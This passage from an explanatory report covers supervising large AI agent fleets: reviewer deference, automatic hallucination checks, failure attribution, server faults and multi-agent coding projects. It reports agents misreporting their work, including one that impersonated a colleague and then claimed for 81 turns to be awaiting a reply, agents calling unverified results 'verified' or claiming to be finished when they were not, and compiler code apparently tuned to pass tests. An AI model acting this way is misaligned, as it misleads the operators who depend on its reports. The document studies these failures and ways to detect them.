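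Separating the agents removes the effect of order, but a person or program still has to combine their decisions. Bajaj and colleagues used another copy of the model as a judge. With the small model, the judge approved 98% of all applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The large model's judge did better, approving 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high ones. A simple vote count would at least have followed a rule the operator could inspect.

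On balance, the case that reviewers catch errors is stronger than the case that capable models simply defer. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, which used newer models and tasks with checkable answers, agents that checked one another's work made fewer factual errors. The loan study used models from 2024, and its agents had to give their own verdict from the viewpoint of a role, not look for mistakes. Still, it gives operators a good reason not to show a reviewer the previous verdict until it has examined the evidence. Operators can also measure deference by planting a false statement in the first agent's report and comparing how often later agents repeat it with how often copies that never saw the report make the same claim.

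## How well can software catch hallucinations without a person?

Nobody can read 100,000 outputs before using them, so software has to accept or reject them. The table lists the main kinds of automatic check, starting with the one that gives the strongest evidence that an output is correct when it passes.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Code, a proof, a number or a record | Pass or fail | Anything the rule doesn't cover |
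| Source check | A claim and the passage it cites | Whether the passage exists and supports the claim | Errors in the source, and facts left out |
| Uncertainty measure | Several answers to the same question | A score for how much they disagree | Errors that every answer repeats |
| Model judge | An output and instructions for judging it | A verdict, often with reasons | Errors the judge overlooks or would make itself |

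Most operators need more than one kind, because the most trustworthy checks cover the least.

### Exact checks

A compiler accepts or rejects a program by fixed rules. A test runs part of the program and compares the result with the one an engineer expected. A proof checker rejects a formal proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. A database lookup can confirm that an invoice exists. Confident wording has no effect on any of these checks, which is a major advantage over having a model check the work.

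Automated checks work especially well against false reports of work. If an agent reports that all tests pass, the harness can run the tests itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Checking who had received the message would have exposed the mistake at once, but an engineer would have had to think of that check beforehand.

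A program can also pass every test and fail in a case nobody tested. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", according to the explanation Willison quotes. Anthropic says the change had passed several reviews by people and by software, as well as unit tests, which check small pieces of code.

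Exact checks sometimes reject correct answers too. Experts who re-graded answers for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that rule-based graders could fail a correct answer written in an equivalent form, much as a grader set to accept "0.5" might reject "1/2". Some of the reference solutions were also wrong.

### Checking a claim against its source

When a fleet reads contracts, the harness can require each instance to quote the sentence that gives the expiry date. The harness then searches the contract for that sentence, and the search fails if the instance invented it.

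Deciding whether the sentence supports the answer is harder. "The initial term ends on 31 March 2027" supports an expiry date of 31 March only if no clause on a later page renews the contract automatically. Operators usually leave this decision to a model, so the check is only as reliable as that model.

A source check also passes errors that come from the source, such as the wrong currency unit in the project notes described earlier.

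Requiring sources would prevent many fabrications. Wang and colleagues had copies of Claude read 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents, and record where each error began and which checks could have caught it. In 25 runs, the error began when an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran. In 20 runs, most of which began with a fabrication, the most direct remedy was to track where stored facts came from, for example by not storing any claim without a source.

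### Semantic entropy

When software has no source to check an answer against, it can look for signs that the model is guessing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024) introduced the best-known method for doing this. The method looks for *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right mutation, KRAS G12C, on one attempt and the wrong one, KRAS G12D, on another.

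The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together, although the words differ. A language model or a smaller specialised program makes these comparisons.
3. Measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the spread is the entropy

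$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Suppose an instance is asked ten times what year a mill closed. Six answers mean 1961, three mean 1963 and one means 1958, so $H \approx 0.90$. If all ten meant 1961, $H$ would be 0, and if they named ten different years, it would be about 2.3. The operator picks a threshold and withholds or flags the answer when $H$ is above it. Farquhar and colleagues also have a version that weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them, but simple counting works about as well.

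To check a longer text, software splits it into single claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The model then answers each question three more times. Farquhar and colleagues tested this method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, and it detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

The grouping step can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the software put the two answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

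Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for a measure that also counted differences in wording, and guessing would give 50%. The models date from 2023, so results may differ for late-2026 models. Later work such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (April 2026) also treats inconsistent answers as the sign of a confabulation.

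Any such method misses errors that the model repeats consistently, because it measures whether the answers agree, not whether they are true. In the earlier example where every copy mislabelled the same 500 of 10,000 documents, the entropy for those 500 would be zero, as it would be for correct answers, and asking a hundred times wouldn't help. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar said that AI's most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones. If training removes arbitrary guesses faster than shared misreadings, the method will catch a shrinking share of the errors that remain.

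### Model judges

A *model judge* is a model that receives an output, usually with the task and some evidence, and decides whether the output is acceptable. Unlike a compiler, it can check almost anything, including whether a progress report matches what the agent did.

Wang and colleagues estimate that a separate judge could have caught the error in 74% of the 95 failed runs, compared with 43% for checking agents' beliefs against the files or websites they were working with, 38% for tracking the sources of stored facts and 21% for tests. The judge does well because 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before they failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

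The 74% is probably too high. A model made these estimates, and nobody checked how often people would agree with them or reran the tasks with a judge in place. Even when an agent or tool flagged a problem, as happened in 29 of the runs, no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested how well judges find an error that is known to be there. They used 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, each 30 steps long. Other researchers had inserted one mistake into each run. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed before finding it. GPT-4.1 picked the faulty step in 58.8% of the runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%.

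A simple program that scored the words in each step separately found the faulty step every time. It never compared one step with another, so it couldn't have detected that the book was missing. The inserted mistakes evidently had recognisable wording. In all but one run, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped after the mistake, a side effect of how the researchers had inserted it.

Small models trained on these runs learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. They scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the mistake. The scores of untrained judges fell by at most 9 points.

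On another benchmark, a similar word-scoring program found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of errors that agents had made themselves. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the agents' own. The two groups contain different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. Operators who test a judge with inserted errors should therefore include real failures from the fleet, or the test may mostly measure how easy the inserted errors are to recognise.

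*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a judge separately for each quality it assesses. For hospitals, it proposes that judges and other automatic checks screen outputs often and cheaply, and that people review the ones they flag.

### A good detector on a large batch

Suppose 2% of 100,000 outputs are wrong, and a detector catches 90% of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the good ones. It catches 1,800 of the 2,000 errors and misses 200, but it also flags 4,900 good outputs. Only 27% of the 6,700 flagged outputs are wrong.

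Reviewers will find nothing wrong in almost three in four of these flags, but to find as many errors by reading outputs at random, they would have to read about 90,000. If they correct every real error among the flags, the share of wrong outputs falls from 2% to 0.2%.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

| Case | Flags | Real errors among the flags | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
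| Original example | 6,700 | 27% | 200 |
| Only 0.2% of outputs are wrong | 5,170 | 3.5% | 20 |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.5% of good outputs | 2,290 | 79% | 200 |
| A second, independent detector rechecks the flags | 1,865 | 87% | 380 |

A better model barely reduces the number of flags, because most of them were false alarms. Reviewers then find an error only about once in 29 flags, which makes their work duller, and they may stop looking carefully. Cutting false alarms helps much more. Adding a second detector with the same error rates also removes most of the false alarms, but it wrongly clears 180 of the errors the first one caught. It removes fewer false alarms if the two detectors tend to flag the same good outputs.

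Semantic entropy, at least as Farquhar and colleagues measured it, is less accurate than the detector in this example. Given a random pair of one wrong output and one good one, the example detector has a $0.9 \times 0.95$, or 85.5%, chance of flagging the wrong one and passing the good one, so it would rank at least 85.5% of such pairs correctly. Semantic entropy ranked 79% correctly, so no threshold would let it catch 90% of errors with only 5% false alarms.

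### Finding where a failed run went wrong

When a team of agents fails, the operator wants to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the first large test of whether software can identify both. They defined the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. Three experts took about 84 hours to label them, or 27 minutes per run.

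GPT-4o then searched the runs for mistakes in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% correct on average, while reading one step at a time was best for naming the step, with 14.2%. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

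Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the same collection. In the table, short runs average 9 steps and long ones 29. The GPT-4o row shows that model's highest score across the three methods, with or without the task's correct answer.

| Judge | Agent, short runs, % | Step, short runs, % | Agent, long runs, % | Step, long runs, % |
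|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.3 | 25.5 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, leading commercial models found 25% to 39% of the faulty steps in long runs, while much smaller models found at most 11%. They call the commercial models only modestly better, but the gap looks larger than that. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 long runs, though, so a single run would change a score by almost 4 points and the ranking of the top models would mean little. *CatchBench* (2026) has a similar problem. A leading model ranked first at locating errors, but seven other judges had similar scores on the 126 cases.

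An approximate location may be good enough if a person only needs to know where to start reading. In tests reported in *DeFA* (2026), judges that read one step at a time identified the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs and came within three steps in about 60%. Coming within three steps does little to narrow the search in most Who&When runs, because about two-thirds of them have at most ten steps, and a window of three steps on either side covers most of such a run.

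The internal activations of some small models seem to contain more information about errors than their output does. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model. On short runs, the probe found the faulty step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers identified it at most 14.3% of the time. A similar probe in Xu and Gao's study found 78% of inserted errors but only 31% of natural ones, which is a reason for some caution.

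This is hard partly because a failure often has no single obvious cause. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest error that led to each failure, and in 37 of 88 runs from Who&When they placed it before the step that human experts had marked. Often the wrong assumption was already in the plan, and the marked step acted on it. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), a study of one working product, pairs of models that read the same 20 failures picked the same decisive event in only 9 to 12 of them. The study's automatic analyser agreed with each model in only 6 or 7.

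The advice that follows a diagnosis can vary just as much. In the same study, two Claude models examined one failure a total of 12 times. The finance agent had relied on an out-of-date company filing. The models most often recommended changing the prompt, but in other attempts recommended changing the system's architecture, a tool's description or the way the software coordinates the work.

A more basic fault is that some labels in Who&When blame agents that had nothing to do with the failure. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of its 58 long runs ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The experts' labels for these runs nearly always blame an uninvolved agent, most often the one that browses the web. A judge that repeats the experts' choice can therefore score well on these runs while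 telling the operator to repair the wrong part.

Newer test collections avoid some of these problems but have others. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting one error into a successful run. The cause of each failure is therefore certain, but some of the errors are easy to recognise by their wording, as in Xu and Gao's text-game runs, which come from this collection. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), people labelled natural failures after three models had suggested answers, which may have biased the labels towards answers that models tend to give.

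Diagnosis is more useful across many runs than for a single run. All three of the original methods scored poorly on single runs, but they correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across all runs. An operator with 500 failed runs can use that finding to decide which agent's instructions to rewrite first.

### When the fault is in the servers

Outputs can get worse even when the model and the prompts haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a case. Users began to complain about Claude's answers in early August 2025, but the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in its infrastructure.

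From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, 0.8% at first, went to servers set up for much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their later requests tended to go there too, so some people got one bad answer after another while most noticed nothing. In a fleet, the same fault could ruin a few agents' work and leave the rest unaffected.

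On 25 August, a configuration mistake began to put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious syntax errors into some code. A change made the same day exposed a compiler fault that sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. Engineers struggled to reproduce the compiler fault because it came and went depending on what the computer had done just before and whether debugging tools were on.

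Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and these didn't show the damage users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it may still pass a test that scores only the final answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

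A routine test can easily miss a fault like the first one. As a rough example, suppose a model normally fails 2% of test questions and a faulty server raises that to 10%. On a test of 1,000 questions, we would expect 20 failures without the fault and 20.6 if it affects 0.8% of requests. Chance alone typically moves the count by four or five, so nobody would notice the difference. If the fault affects 16% of requests, we would expect about 33 failures, which is hard to miss. If the test doesn't use the same servers as the customers, it may show no change at all.

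Sorting the failures by server would reveal the problem much sooner, because the comparison would be between 10% and 2%. Kellogg and colleagues make a similar proposal for hospitals that use one model for several tasks. In their hypothetical example, reviewers occasionally notice missing information in discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions. The errors are too rare in any one task to form a pattern, but together they show that the model leaves things out when its input is too long. Fleet operators can do the same if the harness records the server, model version and prompt length for every output.

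Anthropic has since added a test that checks for unexpected characters before new software goes live. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and it asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

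## What happened when hundreds of agents built one piece of software?

Tests on small teams and puzzles can't show whether hundreds of agents can build something large together. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, tried this twice in 2026, first with a web browser and then with a database. Two Anthropic employees ran comparable projects with 16 and 64 agents. All four accounts come mainly from people whose employers sell the agents or the models, so outside checks of the code are important.

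### Twenty agents at the pace of three

Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind the browser, started it as a side project in November 2025. He asked a single agent for a plan and kept telling it to continue, but it lost track of the work and often declared success far too early. He then had an agent list the major tasks and their dependencies, and manually started other agents on those tasks. The work went faster, but the results were hardly better.

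His next design gave every agent the same role. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file, and a lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task. *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Lin's earlier post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, puts the figure at two or three. Some agents failed to release the lock or crashed while holding it, others changed the file without taking the lock, and more prompting didn't help.

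A single shared lock would have limited the fleet even if the agents had used it perfectly. If each agent has to hold the lock for a share $h$ of its working time, the fleet can do at most $1/h$ agents' worth of work. A pace of two or three agents' worth of work suggests that each agent needed the lock for a third to a half of its working time.

Lin then replaced the lock with a version check. This removed much of the waiting, but no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole, and the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

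### Planners and workers

Lin redesigned the system several more times before finding a division of labour that worked. In the first redesign, a planner wrote a complete plan, an executor gave its tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. A round couldn't end until its slowest worker finished. Lin then merged the planner and the executor into one agent, which slept at random, did the workers' tasks itself and claimed to be finished when it wasn't. He thinks he had given it too many jobs at once.

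In the final design, a root planner divides the project into tasks and writes no code. It can hand a large part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works in its own copy of the code and never communicates with other workers. When it finishes, it sends a report, including any concerns, to the planner that requested the task. Five hundred agents arranged this way have 499 reporting lines, whereas connecting every agent to every other would take 124,750.

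Lin also removed an *integrator*, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes. Hundreds of workers were queuing for this one agent, so it had become a bottleneck much like the lock.

The fleet then ran for about a week. Lin said in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, roughly 300 on each machine, and that most commits (saved sets of changes) had no merge conflicts. The rate peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, but the project had nearly 30,000 commits in total, so the average over the week can't have been much above 180 an hour.

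Some of the delays came from the machine's disk rather than from how the agents divided their work. The disk couldn't keep up when hundreds of agents compiled the code at once. A later run split the code into many self-contained packages, and throughput rose several times over because the agents spent much less time waiting for the compiler.

### Letting small errors through

At first, Lin required the whole codebase to be correct before every commit, so a single typo could stop the entire fleet. Agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it and overwrote one another's repairs. When he dropped the requirement, other agents usually fixed such errors within a few commits, and he describes the resulting error rate as "small and constant".

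A rough calculation shows why the strict rule slowed the fleet so much. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 commits an hour, 2% of the commits break something, and each break takes 15 minutes to repair. Under the strict rule, each of the 20 breaks would stop every agent for 15 minutes, so an hour's worth of commits would take six hours. Under the relaxed rule, the fleet would still make 1,000 commits an hour, with an average of five breaks unrepaired at any moment.

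The disadvantage is that the code is almost never entirely correct. If the breaks are independent, the chance of finding none at any moment is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. A fleet ten times as large with the same error rate per commit would have 50 unrepaired breaks on average and practically never have a working version. So even a constant error rate doesn't give the operator a usable program. Lin therefore takes regular snapshots and has an agent repair each one before release. He doesn't publish the error rate or say how long these repairs take, so nobody outside Cursor can check whether the rate stays constant as a fleet grows.

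### Did the browser work?

Cursor announced the browser on 14 January 2026. Two days later, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that it didn't compile. The developer got 34 errors, couldn't find a version that compiled cleanly in the last 100 commits, and noted that the project had accepted recent changes despite failed automatic checks.

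embedding-shapes suspected that the agents had never run the compiler. That is probably wrong, since an activity log from Lin's demonstration the following week shows them running it. A fleet that tolerates small errors would also fail this test at almost any moment, and at the average pace 100 commits cover only about half an hour. But Cursor had released the code without pointing to any version that worked, and its own method calls for a repair pass before release.

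Cursor soon added build instructions. Willison (2026) followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Pages were legible and mostly correct, though the tab title was garbled and a huge plus sign appeared near Google's search button. JavaScript, which most modern websites depend on, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it.

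Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had described the rendering engine as written from scratch. A Hacker News commenter, nindalf, pointed out that the browser used existing libraries to read web pages and run JavaScript, and called it an existing browser "with extra steps". That goes too far, because its obvious display faults show that the agents hadn't simply wrapped a finished engine. Lin told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. One agent had added an existing JavaScript engine because the fleet's own wasn't ready. A later run came with a list of libraries that agents couldn't use.

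Cursor didn't present the browser as a finished product. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, said he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

It's also unclear that the job needed a fleet. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent and produced a basic browser in 20,000 lines, with no third-party Rust libraries. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines. Willison had expected such a project to need a sophisticated fleet and millions of lines, and changed his mind. In a forum discussion with another user, Imustaskforhelp, he wrote that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of parallel agents were worthwhile.

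Cursor attempted much more of a browser than embedding-shapes did, and nobody could steer Cursor's fleet once it had started, whereas embedding-shapes steered the agent throughout. Despite these differences, Cursor's browser is better evidence that a large fleet can keep working than that it can achieve more than one well-directed agent can.

### Rebuilding SQLite

For its second experiment, in July 2026, Cursor had agents rebuild SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and web browsers. According to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the agents had to write it in the programming language Rust from SQLite's 835-page manual, without access to the internet, SQLite's source code or its tests. Cursor graded the result with sqllogictest, a collection of millions of database queries with known answers, and never told the agents about it.

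The old and new harnesses each ran with the same four combinations of models. After four hours, the new harness scored between 73% and 85%, and the old one between 11% and 77%. The new harness did better with every combination, and all four of its runs eventually reached 100%.

The old harness did worst with the model Grok 4.5, and Cursor stopped that run before the two-hour mark.

| Grok 4.5 | Old harness | New harness |
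|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 before Cursor stopped the run | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the codebase | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

Conflicts fell so far largely because the new fleet made far fewer commits. The old run had about one conflict per commit. If the new run kept its early pace for four hours, it made about 2,000 commits, so it could have had as many as one conflict for every two commits. Most of the old fleet's commits seem to have been agents redoing or undoing one another's work. A count of commits or tokens is therefore a poor measure of what a fleet achieves, and Lin's earlier claim that the browser system gave "linear scaling of token throughput" doesn't show that useful work grew at the same rate.

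Given enough time, the old harness could also do well, but it wrote much more code. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, it passed the full suite with 64,305 lines, while the new harness did so with 9,908. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner, it reached 97% with 19,013 lines, while the new harness reached 100% with 4,645.

### What changed in the harness

Cursor wrote its own version control system to replace Git, partly because Git's locks were too slow for hundreds of agents. It also changed how the harness handled several kinds of collision.

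When two workers changed the same lines, the second had to stop, understand the first one's task and combine the two changes. Workers did this badly, usually overwriting the other change or giving up their own. In the new harness, a third agent with no stake in either task merges the changes.

A merge agent can't settle a disagreement about design. If one planner decides to store dates in the database as text and another decides to store them as numbers, their workers will keep reversing each other's changes. Planners therefore record such decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision references its document, and the compiler checks the reference. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the new decision reaches the affected code through the references. Cursor also instructs planners never to leave the same question to two branches of the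 tree.

Files that many agents need tend to grow, because each agent adds a little and none is responsible for the total size. In the old Grok run, 1,173 different agents touched the most contested file. Workers can now flag an oversized file. The harness software then locks it against new commits while another agent, assigned only to this task, splits it into smaller files.

Agents also hesitated to change central code that others relied on, even when it was wrong. The new harness lets them break it on purpose and leave a comment explaining why. When other agents' code then stops compiling, the error leads those agents to the comment, and they can adapt their own parts.

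To catch mistakes, Cursor used several reviewers with different information. One might see everything the worker did, another only the finished output, and a third only the codebase. Some reviewers ran on different models. Lin suspects that this contributed a lot to the quality of the runs. That fits the earlier finding that a second reviewer helps little when both reviewers miss the same mistakes. He doesn't report how many errors each kind of reviewer caught.

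Finally, the agents maintained a short guide for one another, which the harness gave to every new agent at the start. This saves agents from rediscovering the same surprise. But a false note in the guide would reach the whole fleet, and Cursor does not report how often that happened.

### The price of a run and a model that didn't fit

The cheapest of the graded runs cost about an eighth as much as the most expensive. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists the totals:

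| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so their price had the largest effect on the total cost. They cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the run that used Composer workers under Opus. These figures cover only the models, not the engineers who designed the harness.

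Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, in place of GPT-5.5. But Sol responded more strongly to literal and emphatic wording in the prompts, and the fleet fell into "runaway spirals" that the other models hadn't produced. Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts, and rewriting them for only one model would have made the comparison unfair. Leaving Sol out was reasonable, but the published results therefore omit the model that apparently handled the harness worst. Operators may also see a fleet that runs smoothly stop doing so after a model upgrade.

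### How far to trust the SQLite results

Cursor designed the harness, ran the experiment and graded the results. It also makes Composer, so the finding that cheap workers are good enough favours its own product, as *Cursor Agent Swarms* points out. The company's new owner, SpaceX, makes Grok. Cursor's staff did check the code for cheating and shortcuts after each run.

Cursor changed many things at once and never removed them one at a time, so nobody can tell whether the merge agent, the design documents or the reviewers caused the improvement. It reports only one run of each harness for each combination of models, even though agents chose their own strategies and some runs scored low for hours before their scores jumped. It also didn't vary the number of agents or formally grade a single agent on the same task. The experiment is good evidence that the new harness beats the old one, but it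 provides little evidence about whether problems grow with the number of agents.

The grading also has limits. The suite checks whether queries return the right answers, but not, for example, whether the database survives a power cut. SQLite has more than 100,000 lines of code, so a version with 4,645 lines almost certainly lacks many of its features. SQLite's own tests are far more demanding. According to a comment on *building sqlite with a small swarm*, which describes a smaller attempt by Claude, Codex and Gemini, there are millions of them, plus about a billion automatically altered tests a day.

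Keeping the suite secret was a strength, since the agents couldn't write code just to pass it. But SQLite's source code is public and was probably in the models' training data, so the agents could have remembered parts of it even though it was withheld from them.

Nobody seems to have published an independent check. Cursor released the code from only one run, which used Opus 4.8 without cheaper workers, and it graded that run only informally. Lin writes that the code looks great at first glance and that Cursor hasn't analysed it more deeply.

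### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, according to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

There were no planners. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent picked another task. Locks had failed at Cursor but worked here, probably because each task had its own lock and an agent that lost a claim didn't wait.

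Parallel work was easy while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was effectively one giant test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. They all kept working but together achieved no more than one agent would have.

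Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that people have used for decades. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the files from the new compiler were fine. If it didn't, the agent switched some of those files to GCC and tried again until it had found the faulty ones. Each agent had different files and so tended to find different bugs. The method is clever, but it requires a finished program that already does the same job.

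The compiler built a working Linux kernel and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. It still relied on GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Near the end, new features and fixes frequently broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the remaining limitations but didn't fully succeed.

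Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, examined the code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, with a sound and familiar structure but nothing new. He found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests, and expects the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite. The compiler's reported bugs appear to confirm this. The 99% is therefore a poor guide to how the compiler would perform on most users' own code.

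### Moving Bun to Rust

The most practical result comes from Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he mostly used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner set up four separate copies of the code with 16 agents in each, and barred the agents from running slow commands, including Rust's build tool. The agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and two reviewing agents tried to find fault with every commit. Nothing compiled when the translation was finished, and the agents then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours. Sumner tolerated errors even more than Lin did,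 since nobody expected the program to work until the translation was complete.

The project took 11 days and, according to The Decoder, cost about $165,000. People outside the team can confirm that the result is in use. In July, Willison searched the installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new version of Bun. A reader's trick showed that it was running Bun 1.4.0, which he noted hadn't yet had a regular public release. Anthropic had therefore put the new version into a product on a very large number of machines within weeks. Bun is not the only such case at Anthropic, which says its developers migrated ten code packages in one month.

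Translation suits a fleet because the old program already contained every design decision, so agents could work on different files without agreeing on anything new.

### What the tests supplied and what people did

The four projects differ most in how much the agents could check their work against. Bun's agents had the original program and a test suite of a million assertions that worked for either language. The compiler's agents had large test suites and GCC. The browser's agents had the official web specifications and, for a time, reference images of pages to compare with their own. The SQLite agents had only the manual, although Cursor needed a ready-made test suite to judge the result.

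Bun ended up in a working product and the browser didn't, as we would expect if ready-made tests are essential. But Bun also had a newer model, an easier kind of task and an experienced engineer watching throughout, so the four cases can't show how much the tests contributed. A company that wants entirely new software usually has no existing tests and would have to write them first.

Carlini spent most of his time on this. He had to design the tests for agents, which work differently from people. Long error messages crowd out an agent's other information, so his tests printed only a few lines. Agents also can't tell how much time has passed and would run tests for hours, so he added a fast option that ran 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognise anything it had broken, but the samples differed between agents and together covered everything.

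Once the browser run had started, Lin could only stop it, so he did his work between runs. When instructions were vague, agents worked in depth on features that hardly any website uses. Planners created only a few tasks when he asked for "many tasks", but far more when he asked for 20 to 100. Some of the code the agents wrote could deadlock. A person would notice that a program had frozen, but the agents often didn't, so his team added software that limited each process and let the system recover.

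Sumner supervised the agents much more closely. In a passage that Willison quotes, Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days reading their output for problems. When he found one, he told Claude to change the loop that produced the code.

All three could correct many agents with one change because the same problem tended to occur across the fleet. Lin's team found, for instance, that many agents were running the same Git command at once and interfering with one another. This favours the optimists, since the human work grew with the number of different problems, which can be much smaller than the number of agents. But someone has to notice each problem first, and none of the four accounts gives the number of hours people spent looking for problems.

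## How many agents can one person supervise?

The number of agents one person can supervise depends mainly on how often each agent needs attention and for how long. Researchers who design controls for robots have studied the same problem for more than twenty years.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. If each robot or agent works unattended for $U$ minutes and then needs $A$ minutes of attention,

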